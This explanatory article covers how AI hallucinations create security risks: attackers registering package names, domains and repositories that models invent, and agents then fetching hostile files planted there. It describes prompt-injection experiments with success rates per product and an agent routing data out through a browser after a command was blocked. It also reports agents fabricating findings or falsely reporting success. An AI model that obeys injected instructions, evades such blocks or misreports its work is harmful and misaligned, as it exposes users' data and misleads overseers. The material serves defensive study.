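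Registries can block package names that models are known to invent. PyPI already prohibits some names, but its security team told Churilov that 41 of the names on the original list could still be registered, and Socket found 12 still open on npm. Sonatype warns that blocklists help mainly against packages that have already been identified, since attackers can easily choose new names. This is less of a problem with slopsquatting, because the attacker has to use names that models actually produce. Blocking only the 104 shared names would cover about two-fifths of the mentions of invented packages in Churilov's data. The rest are spread over more than two thousand names, and new models will presumably add their own.

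A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same thing. This prevents a package from changing unnoticed, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a bad package in the first place, and it can keep that package in the project. DZone reports that `unused-imports` was still drawing 233 downloads a week in February 2026, after npm had replaced the malicious package. Either AI tools were still recommending it or it was already in lockfiles. Sonatype advises victims to search lockfiles, caches and internal mirrors for leftover copies.

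A list of approved packages addresses the first choice. If developers and agents can install only from the list, an attempt to install an invented package fails whether or not an attacker has registered its name. However, somebody has to review each addition, and a reviewer in a hurry may rely on the same superficial signs as everyone else. 張 describes a related proposal from the Chinese company Tencent, which would intercept an agent's install command before it runs. A company could enforce the list at that point.

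Some teams refuse any package younger than a set age. This would have stopped the package in the Softjourn account, and probably much of the August flood. It works less well against a patient attacker. When Misal and Raj published their findings in March 2026, 81 of the 88 PhantomRaven packages they covered were still on npm, and the oldest of the 88 dated from November. Because the harmful code sat on the package author's server, the author could also have left a package harmless until it was old enough and then changed what it fetched. 張 describes a North Korean campaign that published clean versions first to gain trust and added the malicious code later. A slopsquatter can wait in the same way if models keep inventing the same name.

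Developers can also block install scripts to stop malicious code from running during installation. *PhantomRaven Wave 5* recommends npm's `--ignore-scripts` option, which would have stopped that attack. The option would not have been enough in August, when the malicious code could also run on import.

Model developers can also try to train models not to invent package names. Churilov describes adaptive unlearning, a method that Spracklen and three co-authors published in 2026. It uses the registry to label each name that a model produces as valid or invented, then suppresses the invented ones. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the registry lists it and the method labels the malicious package valid. Spracklen and co-authors call this oracle poisoning. It would probably be rare, since Churilov found that about 1% of invented names gain a package within six months, but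 an attacker who knew of the method could deliberately register the most frequent names. Labelling names against an older copy of the registry would avoid recently registered malicious packages, but it would also teach the model that legitimate new packages do not exist.

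## What changes when an AI agent fetches an invented address by itself?

An agent may install an invented package before anyone looks at the command. Agents also open web pages, copy code repositories and install add-ons, and in each case the model may have to supply part of the address.

### From a request to a fetch

When a user tells a coding agent to clone a project, the agent copies the project's repository from GitHub. To do this, it needs the full address, which includes the owner's name as well as the project's. Spira, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that people remember project names but not owners, so the agent has to work out the owner. It can search the web, or the model can write an owner from memory. A model that doesn't know the owner may write a plausible one, much as DeepSeek-V3 wrote plausible birthdays. The agent then runs the clone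 command. If an attacker has claimed the address, the agent downloads the attacker's files to the user's machine and may start reading them.

For an AI agent, reading fetched files can be as dangerous as running them. A language model takes in the user's request and the fetched text as a single sequence of tokens, with no dependable boundary between instructions to follow and material to read. In a prompt injection, someone places text in that material so that the model treats it as instructions. The text can be in a web page or in a repository's README, the file that explains how to use the project. For a model that reads camera images, it could be on a road sign. An agent with a terminal can carry out the instructions with the user's permissions.

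A person who follows a bad link to a phishing page still has to type a password, open a download or run code before any harm occurs. *Phantom Squatting*, published in July 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, contrasts this with an agent that fetches and processes the page without any human decision.

Many known prompt injections reach a chosen victim through an email or a calendar invitation. An attacker without such a channel has to publish the injection somewhere and wait for agents to find it. Popular sites are hard to break into, and few agents visit obscure ones. But if models often give the same wrong address for a popular project, an attacker can register that address, and some of the project's users will arrive there by mistake.

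### A test inside real companies

The best evidence that agents outside the laboratory run code from unclaimed names comes from a test in which hallucination was only one possible cause. Many websites publish a file named llms.txt, which describes the site for AI agents and may include install commands. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 such install commands.

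The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company ran one within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. The packages also recorded which program started each installation, and those programs included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several reasons why a company's file might contain an unregistered name, including human error, renamed packages and hallucinated documentation. The test therefore doesn't measure how often hallucinations lead to installations, though it does show that agents at large companies will install code from a name that had no owner until recently.

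The files in this test contained no prompt injection, because the companies that wrote them meant no harm. Deliberate injections in such files seem rare so far. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 files and found injections in only a few.

### Phantom squatting

Phantom squatting applies the idea behind slopsquatting to the web. An attacker registers a domain that language models tend to invent, then uses it for phishing or malware. To estimate the number of such domains, Unit 42 asked two small models from 2025 about the services of 913 well-known brands. The 685,339 prompts produced 2.1 million different web addresses. Security systems flagged 13,229 of these, or 0.61%, as malicious, and another 37% led nowhere. Among the dead addresses, Unit 42 found about 250,000 domains that anyone could still register.

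These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke errors, for example by exploiting models' tendency to accept a false premise. It also excluded every response in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know, so a model could not lower its rate by abstaining. Palo Alto Networks sells filters against such domains, which gives it a reason to present the danger as large.

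The count of 250,000 is also hard to reconcile with Unit 42's breakdown of the dead addresses. About half had an invented path on a registered domain, and another 39.5% had an invented subdomain of an existing domain, such as "billing" in billing.example.com. Only 10.8%, or about 87,600 addresses, had a domain that nobody owned, which is too few to contain 250,000 different domains. Perhaps Unit 42 counted an invented subdomain of an unregistered domain as a subdomain error. If so, the larger number could be right, and the breakdown would understate how many of the dead addresses an attacker could use.

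A model may have reproduced some of the 13,229 malicious addresses from its training data rather than inventing them, so the figure does not measure phantom squatting.

A newly registered domain can pass reputation filters because blocklists depend on earlier reports and reputation scores depend on a period of observation, and a new domain has neither. In the cases Unit 42 observed, harmful content appeared within hours of registration. Attackers can delay detection further by showing automated scanners a harmless page. An organization can block all new domains for a few weeks, but an attacker can wait until the block ends, as with packages. One domain in the study, which imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, had been part of a password-stealing campaign for nearly a year.

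Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. It reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models first produced them. The domain registered after 51 days hosted an imitation of a national postal service's website that offered visitors a malicious Android app.

Unit 42 gives most attention to a phishing kit named Montana Empire. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace, even at the setting that makes their output most predictable. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected payment and identity details. The kit's control panel let its operator relay victims' one-time passwords. A project folder in the kit showed that the attacker had built it with an AI coding assistant.

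Unit 42 concludes that the attacker found the domain the same way Unit 42's own system did, through a language model's prediction. But the folder shows only that the attacker used AI to write the software. A person could easily have thought of the name, since phishing sites often combine a brand with a word such as "login" or "app". Criminals would probably register a few of the 250,000 plausible names on the list even if language models did not exist. As with Churilov's count of registered package names, there is no comparison group.

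Unit 42 also argues that the models cannot have learned the malicious domains in training, because both models came out before anyone registered those domains. This isn't true of the imitation bank, whose domain dates from 1 April 2025, because one of the models came out that June. The phishing sites in the study were real, but Unit 42 doesn't identify any victim whom a language model sent to one.

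### HalluSquatting

In HalluSquatting, an attacker registers the wrong repository or add-on name that models tend to give for an existing, popular resource, and places hostile instructions there. Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 GitHub projects, 100 times per project. The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025 that were trending at the time, and 0.9% of the time for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018.

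The likely reason is that the famous projects were in the training data and most of the recent ones were not. Recently popular projects are therefore the most exposed, because many people ask for them before models have been trained on data that shows who owns them. Training a new model fixes the problem only for projects that already exist. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may well give the right owners for those ten projects, but other projects have become popular since.

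Most of the wrong addresses were of no direct use to an attacker. Only 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects gave an address whose owner name anyone could register. Many others named an existing but unrelated owner, and some contained a placeholder such as "username". But models from all three companies make some of the same errors, so an attacker doesn't always need to know which model a victim uses. Spira and colleagues estimate that registering one well-chosen address would catch 9% to 35% of the wrong answers for a given project.

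The abstract reports wrong names in up to 85% of repository requests and up to 100% of add-on installs, and SecurityWeek repeated both figures. "Up to" refers to the worst case, for a particular combination of model, product and resource. The paper also contains repository rates above 85%, since 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project reached 100%. Results were less extreme for one product in actual use, Google's Gemini CLI, which tried to clone from a wrong address in 47% of 500 runs and from one that an attacker could have registered in 26%. In many of the remaining runs it gave no usable address.

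The errors with add-ons have a different cause. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and connect to a user's messaging apps. It installs add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub. Users ask for a skill by its title, and the assistant must convert it into the skill's unique identifier. In 127 of 140 trials (91%) with 14 skills, OpenClaw chose an identifier that nobody had registered. However, Spira and colleagues picked these skills to represent two naming problems they had already noticed, so the rate for a typical skill on ClawHub is probably well below 91%.

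Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, used a much broader sample of 15,000 requests for skills. Across 12 combinations of model and software, between 6.5% and 62% of the distinct skill names in the answers were invented. A third of the requests were real questions from online forums, many of which no existing skill could answer, so the correct response was often to name no skill. The errors were also repetitive. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same question ten times, it gave its most frequent invented name 7.8 times on average.

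To test the whole attack, Spira and colleagues registered the wrong names for one trending repository and several skills. The copies they published under those names were harmless, and they added hostile instructions only to copies on their own test machines. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the product fetched the planted copy and the instructions then achieved their aim, such as running a program or sending out the user's conversation.

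| Product | Kind | Fetched the planted resource | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Coding assistant | 7 of 20 | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | Coding assistant | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Coding assistant | 10 of 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | Coding assistant | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Coding assistant | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | Coding assistant | 11 of 20 | 45% |
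| OpenClaw | Personal assistant | 8 to 10 of 10 | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | Personal assistant | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Personal assistant | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The ranges cover different models and aims. Windsurf's 65% comes from only 20 trials, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The repository also suited the attack unusually well, because five of the six models gave the same wrong address for it at least 76% of the time.

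Some products read the hostile file only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run the project. None of the coding assistants refused to continue because of the files' contents, even when the text openly ordered AI agents to run a command. In OpenClaw, only GPT-5.4 Codex fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it still ran the hostile program in four of ten trials.

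The hostile files stayed on the test machines, so the experiments did not show whether GitHub's or ClawHub's malware detection would have caught them. The paper's title refers to a botnet, which is a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. Nobody built one, but it is a possible use of the technique.

### Which remedies work?

The defense with the strongest evidence is making the agent search before it fetches. Spira and colleagues examined 1,381 runs in which Cursor CLI produced a repository address. The address was right 93.4% of the time when the agent had searched the web first, and 0.9% of the time when it had not. Search failed mainly when several projects had similar names.

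Agents often decide for themselves whether to search, and their behavior varies with the model and the wording of the request. When told to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 21%. When asked to print the command instead, Gemini searched 2% of the time and Sonnet 49%. Users can't be expected to know which wording works with which model, so the agent's developer would have to build the search into the fetching tool.

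A general web search may also fail to show whether a skill exists. Yuan and colleagues found high rates of invented skill names even with search switched on. Many of these names are phrases for common tasks, so a search finds plenty of pages about the task whether or not a skill of that name exists. Yuan and colleagues conclude that web search does not solve the problem, but the quality of the search seems to matter. GPT-5.4-mini invented 6.5% of its names with its built-in search, compared with 23% and 26% in two agents that used another search service. They attribute the 6.5% rate mainly to the model's declining to name a skill for 52.5% of requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7, which had no search, declined slightly more often and still invented 37% of its names.

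Searching a catalogue of skills works better. Yuan and colleagues gave four small models the ten closest entries for each request and told them to choose only from those. The share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best-protected model named the right skill only about one time in six. Like an existence check for packages, a catalogue lookup also accepts a malicious entry as readily as a legitimate one.

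Registries could change their naming rules. Spira and colleagues suggest that GitHub could stop different owners from using the same repository name. This would block many wrong addresses, but it would also disrupt programmers, who routinely make their own copies of a project and normally keep its name. Reserving only the invented names that models produce most often would disrupt less. In a test with seven model configurations, Yuan and colleagues found that the 500 most frequent invented names accounted for 57% of all invented recommendations. The test used only 500 prompts, so a list of that length would cover a smaller share of the traffic on a real registry.

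A registry can reserve names at little cost, but a company protecting its brand on the web has to pay for each domain. Unit 42's list contains about 270 domains per brand. If each cost $10 a year, registering them all would cost about $2,700 annually. A bank could easily afford that, but the list comes from only two models, and other models would add more names.

With a watchlist, an organization can block a domain that doesn't exist yet without cutting off any legitimate site, and can unblock it if an honest owner registers it. If the organization waits for a registration before acting, it loses much of the benefit of weeks of warning, because a harmful page can appear within hours. Unit 42 detected the Montana Empire registration on the same day. Unit 42 does not report how many domains on its watchlist went to honest owners, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. A watchlist also does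 not protect against names that its makers failed to predict.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when nobody has predicted the invented name. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which separate them from the rest of the machine. The attack succeeded there every time, but according to NanoClaw's developers it could not get out of the container. It could still take any data inside, so the damage depends on which passwords and files the user puts there.

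Partial limits are easier to get around. ZeroClaw blocked the command that the hostile skill used to send data out, but the agent sent the conversation through the user's browser instead. Requiring approval for each installation may not help much either, because the approval prompt often shows only the skill's name, which looks plausible.

### How vendors responded

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to vendors before publication and printed the replies, which date from February to May 2026. In them, no vendor announced a finished fix. GitHub answered that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the agents. Cursor, which makes one of those agents, excludes prompt injection from its bug bounty program. Anthropic, whose models run in several of the products, replied that the report concerned model output in other companies'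 applications. OpenClaw's developers closed the report because the attack depends on a trusted user installing the skill.

Google filed a bug and left its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Cline promised to consider warnings or other guardrails. ClawHub agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk, but pointed out that a malicious skill would also have to pass its security scans. It was considering reserving high-risk names, checking whether new skills have names close to existing ones, and making assistants verify which skill a user means before installing it.

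## What do invented findings do to security work?

Slopsquatting, phantom squatting and HalluSquatting do harm only if an attacker registers the invented name. Other hallucinations can damage security work even if no attacker exploits them, because defenders use language models to look for flaws, read about attackers, sort alerts and plan responses. Investigating a false finding takes time away from real ones, and defenders who are falsely reassured can leave a threat in place.

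### Four jobs and their errors

Security researchers use models to search source code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit, and to write reports to the software's maintainers. Threat intelligence analysts use models to extract facts from reports about attackers, such as which flaws a group exploits and where its servers are. Security staff use models to sort the alerts that monitoring software produces. During an attack, incident responders can ask a model how to contain it and recover.

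| Job | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed or wrongly dismissed threat |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports | Maintainers spend hours on a flaw that isn't there | The flaw stays in every copy of the software |
| Threat intelligence | A company blocks a harmless address or prepares for the wrong attacker | The attacker's server stays off the blocklist |
| Alert sorting | An analyst investigates normal activity | An intruder stays in the network |
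| Incident response | Staff shut down a healthy server while the attack continues elsewhere | The attacker keeps access after the company thinks it has recovered |

When a model sorts security alerts, its false alarms are much easier to notice than the attacks it misses. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real attacks, and the model wrongly escalates 1% of the harmless alerts and wrongly dismisses one of the real ones. Analysts then receive about 109 alerts, 100 of them false, and discover each false alarm by investigating it. The dismissed attack is among some 9,900 alerts that nobody opens. An analyst who spot-checked 100 of those would have about a 1% chance of picking the attack, and might still overlook it if the model had invented an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled backup.

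### The fabricated reports at curl

The curl project has documented false vulnerability reports in detail for almost three years. curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). The project began running a bug bounty in 2019. Stenberg writes in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) that the money had always attracted people who ran a simple scan and sent in the results without further analysis, but that these reports had never been a big problem.

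Language models made it easy to produce reports that looked like serious research. Stenberg dissects one such report in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report attributed a fault to a function that does not exist in curl. It also included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, showing the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of a crash. The crash does not happen, and the debugger session was invented. Such output is normally good evidence that someone has reproduced a fault, but because language models can invent it, maintainers can no longer use it as a quick sign of a careful reporter.

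Checking reports soon took more time than curl's volunteers could spare. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl, so one false report could take up all of that time.

Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the reports in 2025 up to that point were "AI slop" and about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Of the remaining three-quarters, some would have been ordinary bugs, and others were poor reports that Stenberg called "human slop" because he could not show that a model had written them, though he often suspected it. Obvious fabrications were therefore a minority of the bad reports. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team was spending roughly 30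 to 240 hours for each one it found.

Stenberg tried several ways to deter careless reporters. In May 2025, after a report about a nonexistent function, he announced that he would immediately ban anyone who submitted AI garbage, according to heise's *cURL maintainer*. He added that curl had yet to receive a valid report made with AI help. In a later talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, he said that a form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, he said, and public shaming helped, but not enough. On 1 February 2026 curl closed the bounty, which by July 2025 had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

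### From invented flaws to exaggerated ones

The fabricated reports then almost disappeared. curl had also left HackerOne, the platform through which it received reports, and returned in March 2026 without paying for reports. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By October, the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all with signs of AI help, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had been "practically gone" since spring.

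Closing the bounty removed a reason to send in unchecked output, so the improvement does not by itself show that models hallucinate less. But models had begun to find real flaws in curl while the bounty was still open. *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) says the first valid report that seemed to rely on AI came from Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025. A month later, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI-based code analyzer. The list led to about 50 fixes, and few of the findings were complete false positives. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all just closed a bounty, so better tools probably explain much of the change.

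Current models more often exaggerate real problems. In May 2026, curl received a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that curl's security team spent several hours on the list and agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three of the others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. According to the scan's notes, the model had checked every candidate against the source code before recording it, but this check did not settle whether a finding was a vulnerability. The scan also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives.

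A larger test followed in November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. Its proposed patch would have replaced correct code with the vulnerability it warned about, which is a good reason not to let a scanner apply its own fixes.

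| Period or scan | Findings or reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Not a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, up to early July | About two a week | About 5% | About 20% AI slop, plus other poor reports |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Slop "not a problem anymore" |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 4 (9%) |

In the last row, 91% of the scanner's findings identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were what the scanner had labeled them. An invented debugger session is clearly false, but it is debatable whether the rest of these findings count as hallucinations, because the line between a bug and a vulnerability depends on who could exploit the flaw and how. Human reporters also misjudge that line, and curl had recently raised its own threshold.

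### The cost of telling true from false

Better reports have made more work for curl's maintainers. They can refute a claim about a nonexistent function with one search of the code. A real bug with a working demonstration takes hours or days, because the team has to understand it and decide whether anyone could exploit it. In late October 2026, about ten new reports were arriving every day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October. If each took as long as in 2025, they would take 15 to 120 hours of work a day.

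Scanning code costs much less than reviewing the findings. Stenberg's slides cite an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast Security sells security products and has an interest in making bare scans look expensive, and a team could save time by grouping similar findings. Even if review took a tenth as long, it would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

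Many people have advised Stenberg to ignore AI reports, but a project that refused all AI-assisted reports would have rejected one about a serious flaw that curl fixed in October. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner, and Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) ranks it among the worst in curl in a long time. When a user uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already released, and might then run its own code on the user's machine. The attack requires an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a particular pattern of memory use, among other conditions, so a crash is more likely than code execution. Tong's report included a complete reproduction of the attack, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

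The curl team cannot dismiss minor findings either. Real vulnerabilities receive a public identifier called a CVE. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl declines to issue one, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue it. Since 26 October, curl has instead asked reporters to post anything below HIGH severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess it. More than 90% of reports in recent years fell below that level. Attackers can also read these reports, which gives them a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this because the most serious reports stay private and because reporters almost never understate a problem.

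The overload also delays the handling of new reports. In his weekly email on 5 December, Stenberg mentioned another 25 findings from OSS Scanner, all rated LOW. The team already had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with the release due the following Wednesday, and it put off the new findings until after that.

### Extracting facts about attackers

A maintainer can test a claimed flaw by running the program, but a threat intelligence analyst often has no such test. If an analyst uses a model to avoid reading a report, and the model names the wrong group as the attacker, the analyst has to read the report to notice the mistake.

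*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on 350 threat intelligence reports. It measured accuracy, consistency (whether a model gives the same answer when it repeats a task) and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident.

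Overconfidence is especially harmful in this job because analysts who cannot check everything will check the answers with the lowest stated confidence and skip errors stated with high confidence. Mezzi and colleagues also tried adding solved examples to the prompt and training the models further on labelled reports. Both methods helped only partly, and both require human-labelled reports, which are scarce.

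Developers have since replaced the models of early 2025, so the study is weak evidence of how accurate today's models are. Guessing rates differ widely among the models of late 2026, which suggests that calibration still varies greatly between products. A security team could repeat the test cheaply by running its own model several times on reports whose contents the team already knows.

### Do hallucinations hold attackers back?

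Attackers who use language models also get false results. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations. The agent did most of the work itself, but according to Anthropic it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported obtaining login credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to validate its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

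That obstacle has probably shrunk, at least for finding and exploiting flaws. Stenberg reports that AI tools now often produce good demonstrations of the flaws they find, work that used to be complicated and now takes "a prompt or two". An attacker can test such a demonstration on a private copy of the software and discard it if it fails. In April Stenberg said that attackers could use the same tools to find flaws faster than projects could fix them.

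Attackers also need less certainty than defenders do. The curl team has to assess all 45 findings in a batch, decide how serious each is and repair the real ones without breaking anything, while an attacker needs only one that works. Models are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, but this matters little to an attacker, who can test a finding by trying the attack.

Hallucination still hinders attackers more once they are inside a victim's network. Trying an invented password can set off an alarm, and attackers have no quick way to check whether a model has overstated the value of a stolen document. The curl project's experience involves public source code that anyone can study at leisure, so it gives little indication of how often current models mislead an intruder in an unfamiliar network.

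### A planner that can decline to act

Incident responders also work in live networks, where trying out a bad idea can do damage. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a method for checking a model's suggestions before anyone carries them out. The paper calls an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining until recovery. Examples include patching a flaw that does not exist and shutting down a server unrelated to the attack. This definition is broader than the usual one, since an action can be useless without resting on a false statement.

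The method starts with the system logs, a description of the network and a list of the actions taken so far. From these, the model proposes several candidates for the next action, three in the experiments. For each candidate, the same model then predicts how much longer the recovery would take afterwards. If the $N$ predictions are $T_1,\dots,T_N$ and their average is $\bar T$, the consistency score is

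$$\lambda=\exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar T)^2\right)$$

The score is 1 when all the predictions agree and falls towards 0 as they spread out, at a rate set by the constant $\beta$. If the score is above a threshold $\gamma$, the method selects the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery; otherwise it abstains.

The researchers set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.9, which makes the check strict. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 remaining actions score only 0.55, and even 10, 10 and 11 score 0.82, so if the model predicts in whole numbers, all three predictions must be identical to pass. But the check compares the predictions, not the actions themselves, so three different bad actions will pass if the model makes the same wrong prediction about each.

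After abstaining, the method gets outside feedback on the action it would otherwise have chosen. The feedback can come from a security expert or from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network where the action can do no harm. The method adds the feedback to the model's prompt, and the model proposes new candidates. This repeats until a set of candidates passes. A human operator receives the finished plan.

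The guarantee comes from how the threshold is set. Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which manual inspection showed that the action the method would have selected was hallucinated. They then looked for a threshold that nearly all of these sets fail. To limit a hallucinated case's chance of passing to 5%, the threshold is the 96th-lowest of the 100 scores. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions among the old scores. It passes only if it lands in the top five positions, which has a probability of 5/101, or just under 5%.

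The guarantee limits the chance that a hallucinated action passes. The share of hallucinated actions among those that pass can be much higher or lower. Suppose that 5% of hallucinated actions and half of the good ones pass. If 20% of the model's choices are hallucinated, about 2.4% of the actions that pass are hallucinated. On a harder incident where 80% of the choices are hallucinated, the figure rises to 29%, although the guarantee holds in both cases.

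The proof also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one distribution. Attackers have good reason to try new attacks, and an unfamiliar attack may lead the model to produce consistent but bad suggestions. The feedback loop also makes the assumption less plausible, because each round starts from a changed prompt and gives a bad action another chance to pass.

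A further theorem bounds the total loss over $K$ rounds of feedback, compared with always taking the best possible action. The loss is at most a constant times $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|K\ln K}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. This grows more slowly than $K$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far, and that the feedback is right on average. No one has shown that language models choose this way, and Hammar and colleagues assume it only for the analysis.

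They tested the method on 25 incidents from four public datasets, including ransomware and denial-of-service attacks. Recovery meant stopping the attack from spreading, determining its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, preventing a repeat and restoring service. The method ran on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had trained further for incident response. It needed 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models that worked without the method. The researchers call this number "recovery time", but it counts actions, not hours, so the 26% reduction does not show that a company would resume operating 26% sooner.

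Most of the advantage came from the procedure. When the researchers removed both the predictions and the feedback, the small model needed 21 actions, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro needed. They did not test the larger models with the same procedure, which might have produced even better results, and developers have since replaced all three. The feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or would not work. To get the same help, a real company would have to build a digital twin or find an expert during an attack. The method made 2.24 feedback requests on average, about half of them unnecessary.

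Abstention reduced the average rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. A check that stops 95% of them should have reduced the rate further, unless it also rejected most of the good actions. The test incidents may have differed from the calibration cases, as a real attack probably would.

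## What happens when an agent is wrong about the system it controls?

The incident-response planner described above works from system logs and a list of the actions taken so far. Coding agents keep a similar record. A false entry in that record can lead an agent to destroy data, even with no attacker involved.

### How one false entry spreads

An agent works from a text record of the user's request, the commands it has issued and their output, because it cannot see a disk or database directly. Before every step, the model reads this record and writes the next command. If the record shows that a folder exists, the next command may move files into it, but nothing guarantees that the record matches the machine's actual state.

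A false entry can arise when the model overlooks an error message or reports finishing a step it never carried out, the second of which the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls an execution hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines hallucination more broadly, as any action unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or what it has observed. By that definition, an agent that disobeys a clear order is hallucinating even if it has all the facts right. The software can also be at fault. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that the tool announced success without writing any files. A model that accurately repeats such a message makes a false report without hallucinating.

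In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single false entry in an agent's history. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps for tasks such as email and payments, and stopped an agent just after its first change to the apps' database. They either kept or undid the change, and showed either the original success message or an error message. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four resulting situations in 65 kinds of task. The table gives the share of tasks they completed.

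| | The change had not happened | The change had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Record shows success | 28% | 49% |
| Record shows failure | 45% | 38% |

A false success message therefore reduced performance by 17 percentage points. A false error message also did harm, partly by leading to duplicates. When the change had already added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. In a payment app, a duplicate row could mean paying twice.

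The models repeated the missing change in 53% of runs after a false success message, so they did not always rely on the record. Only the error message stated that no data had changed, which may explain part of the gap between the results for the two messages.

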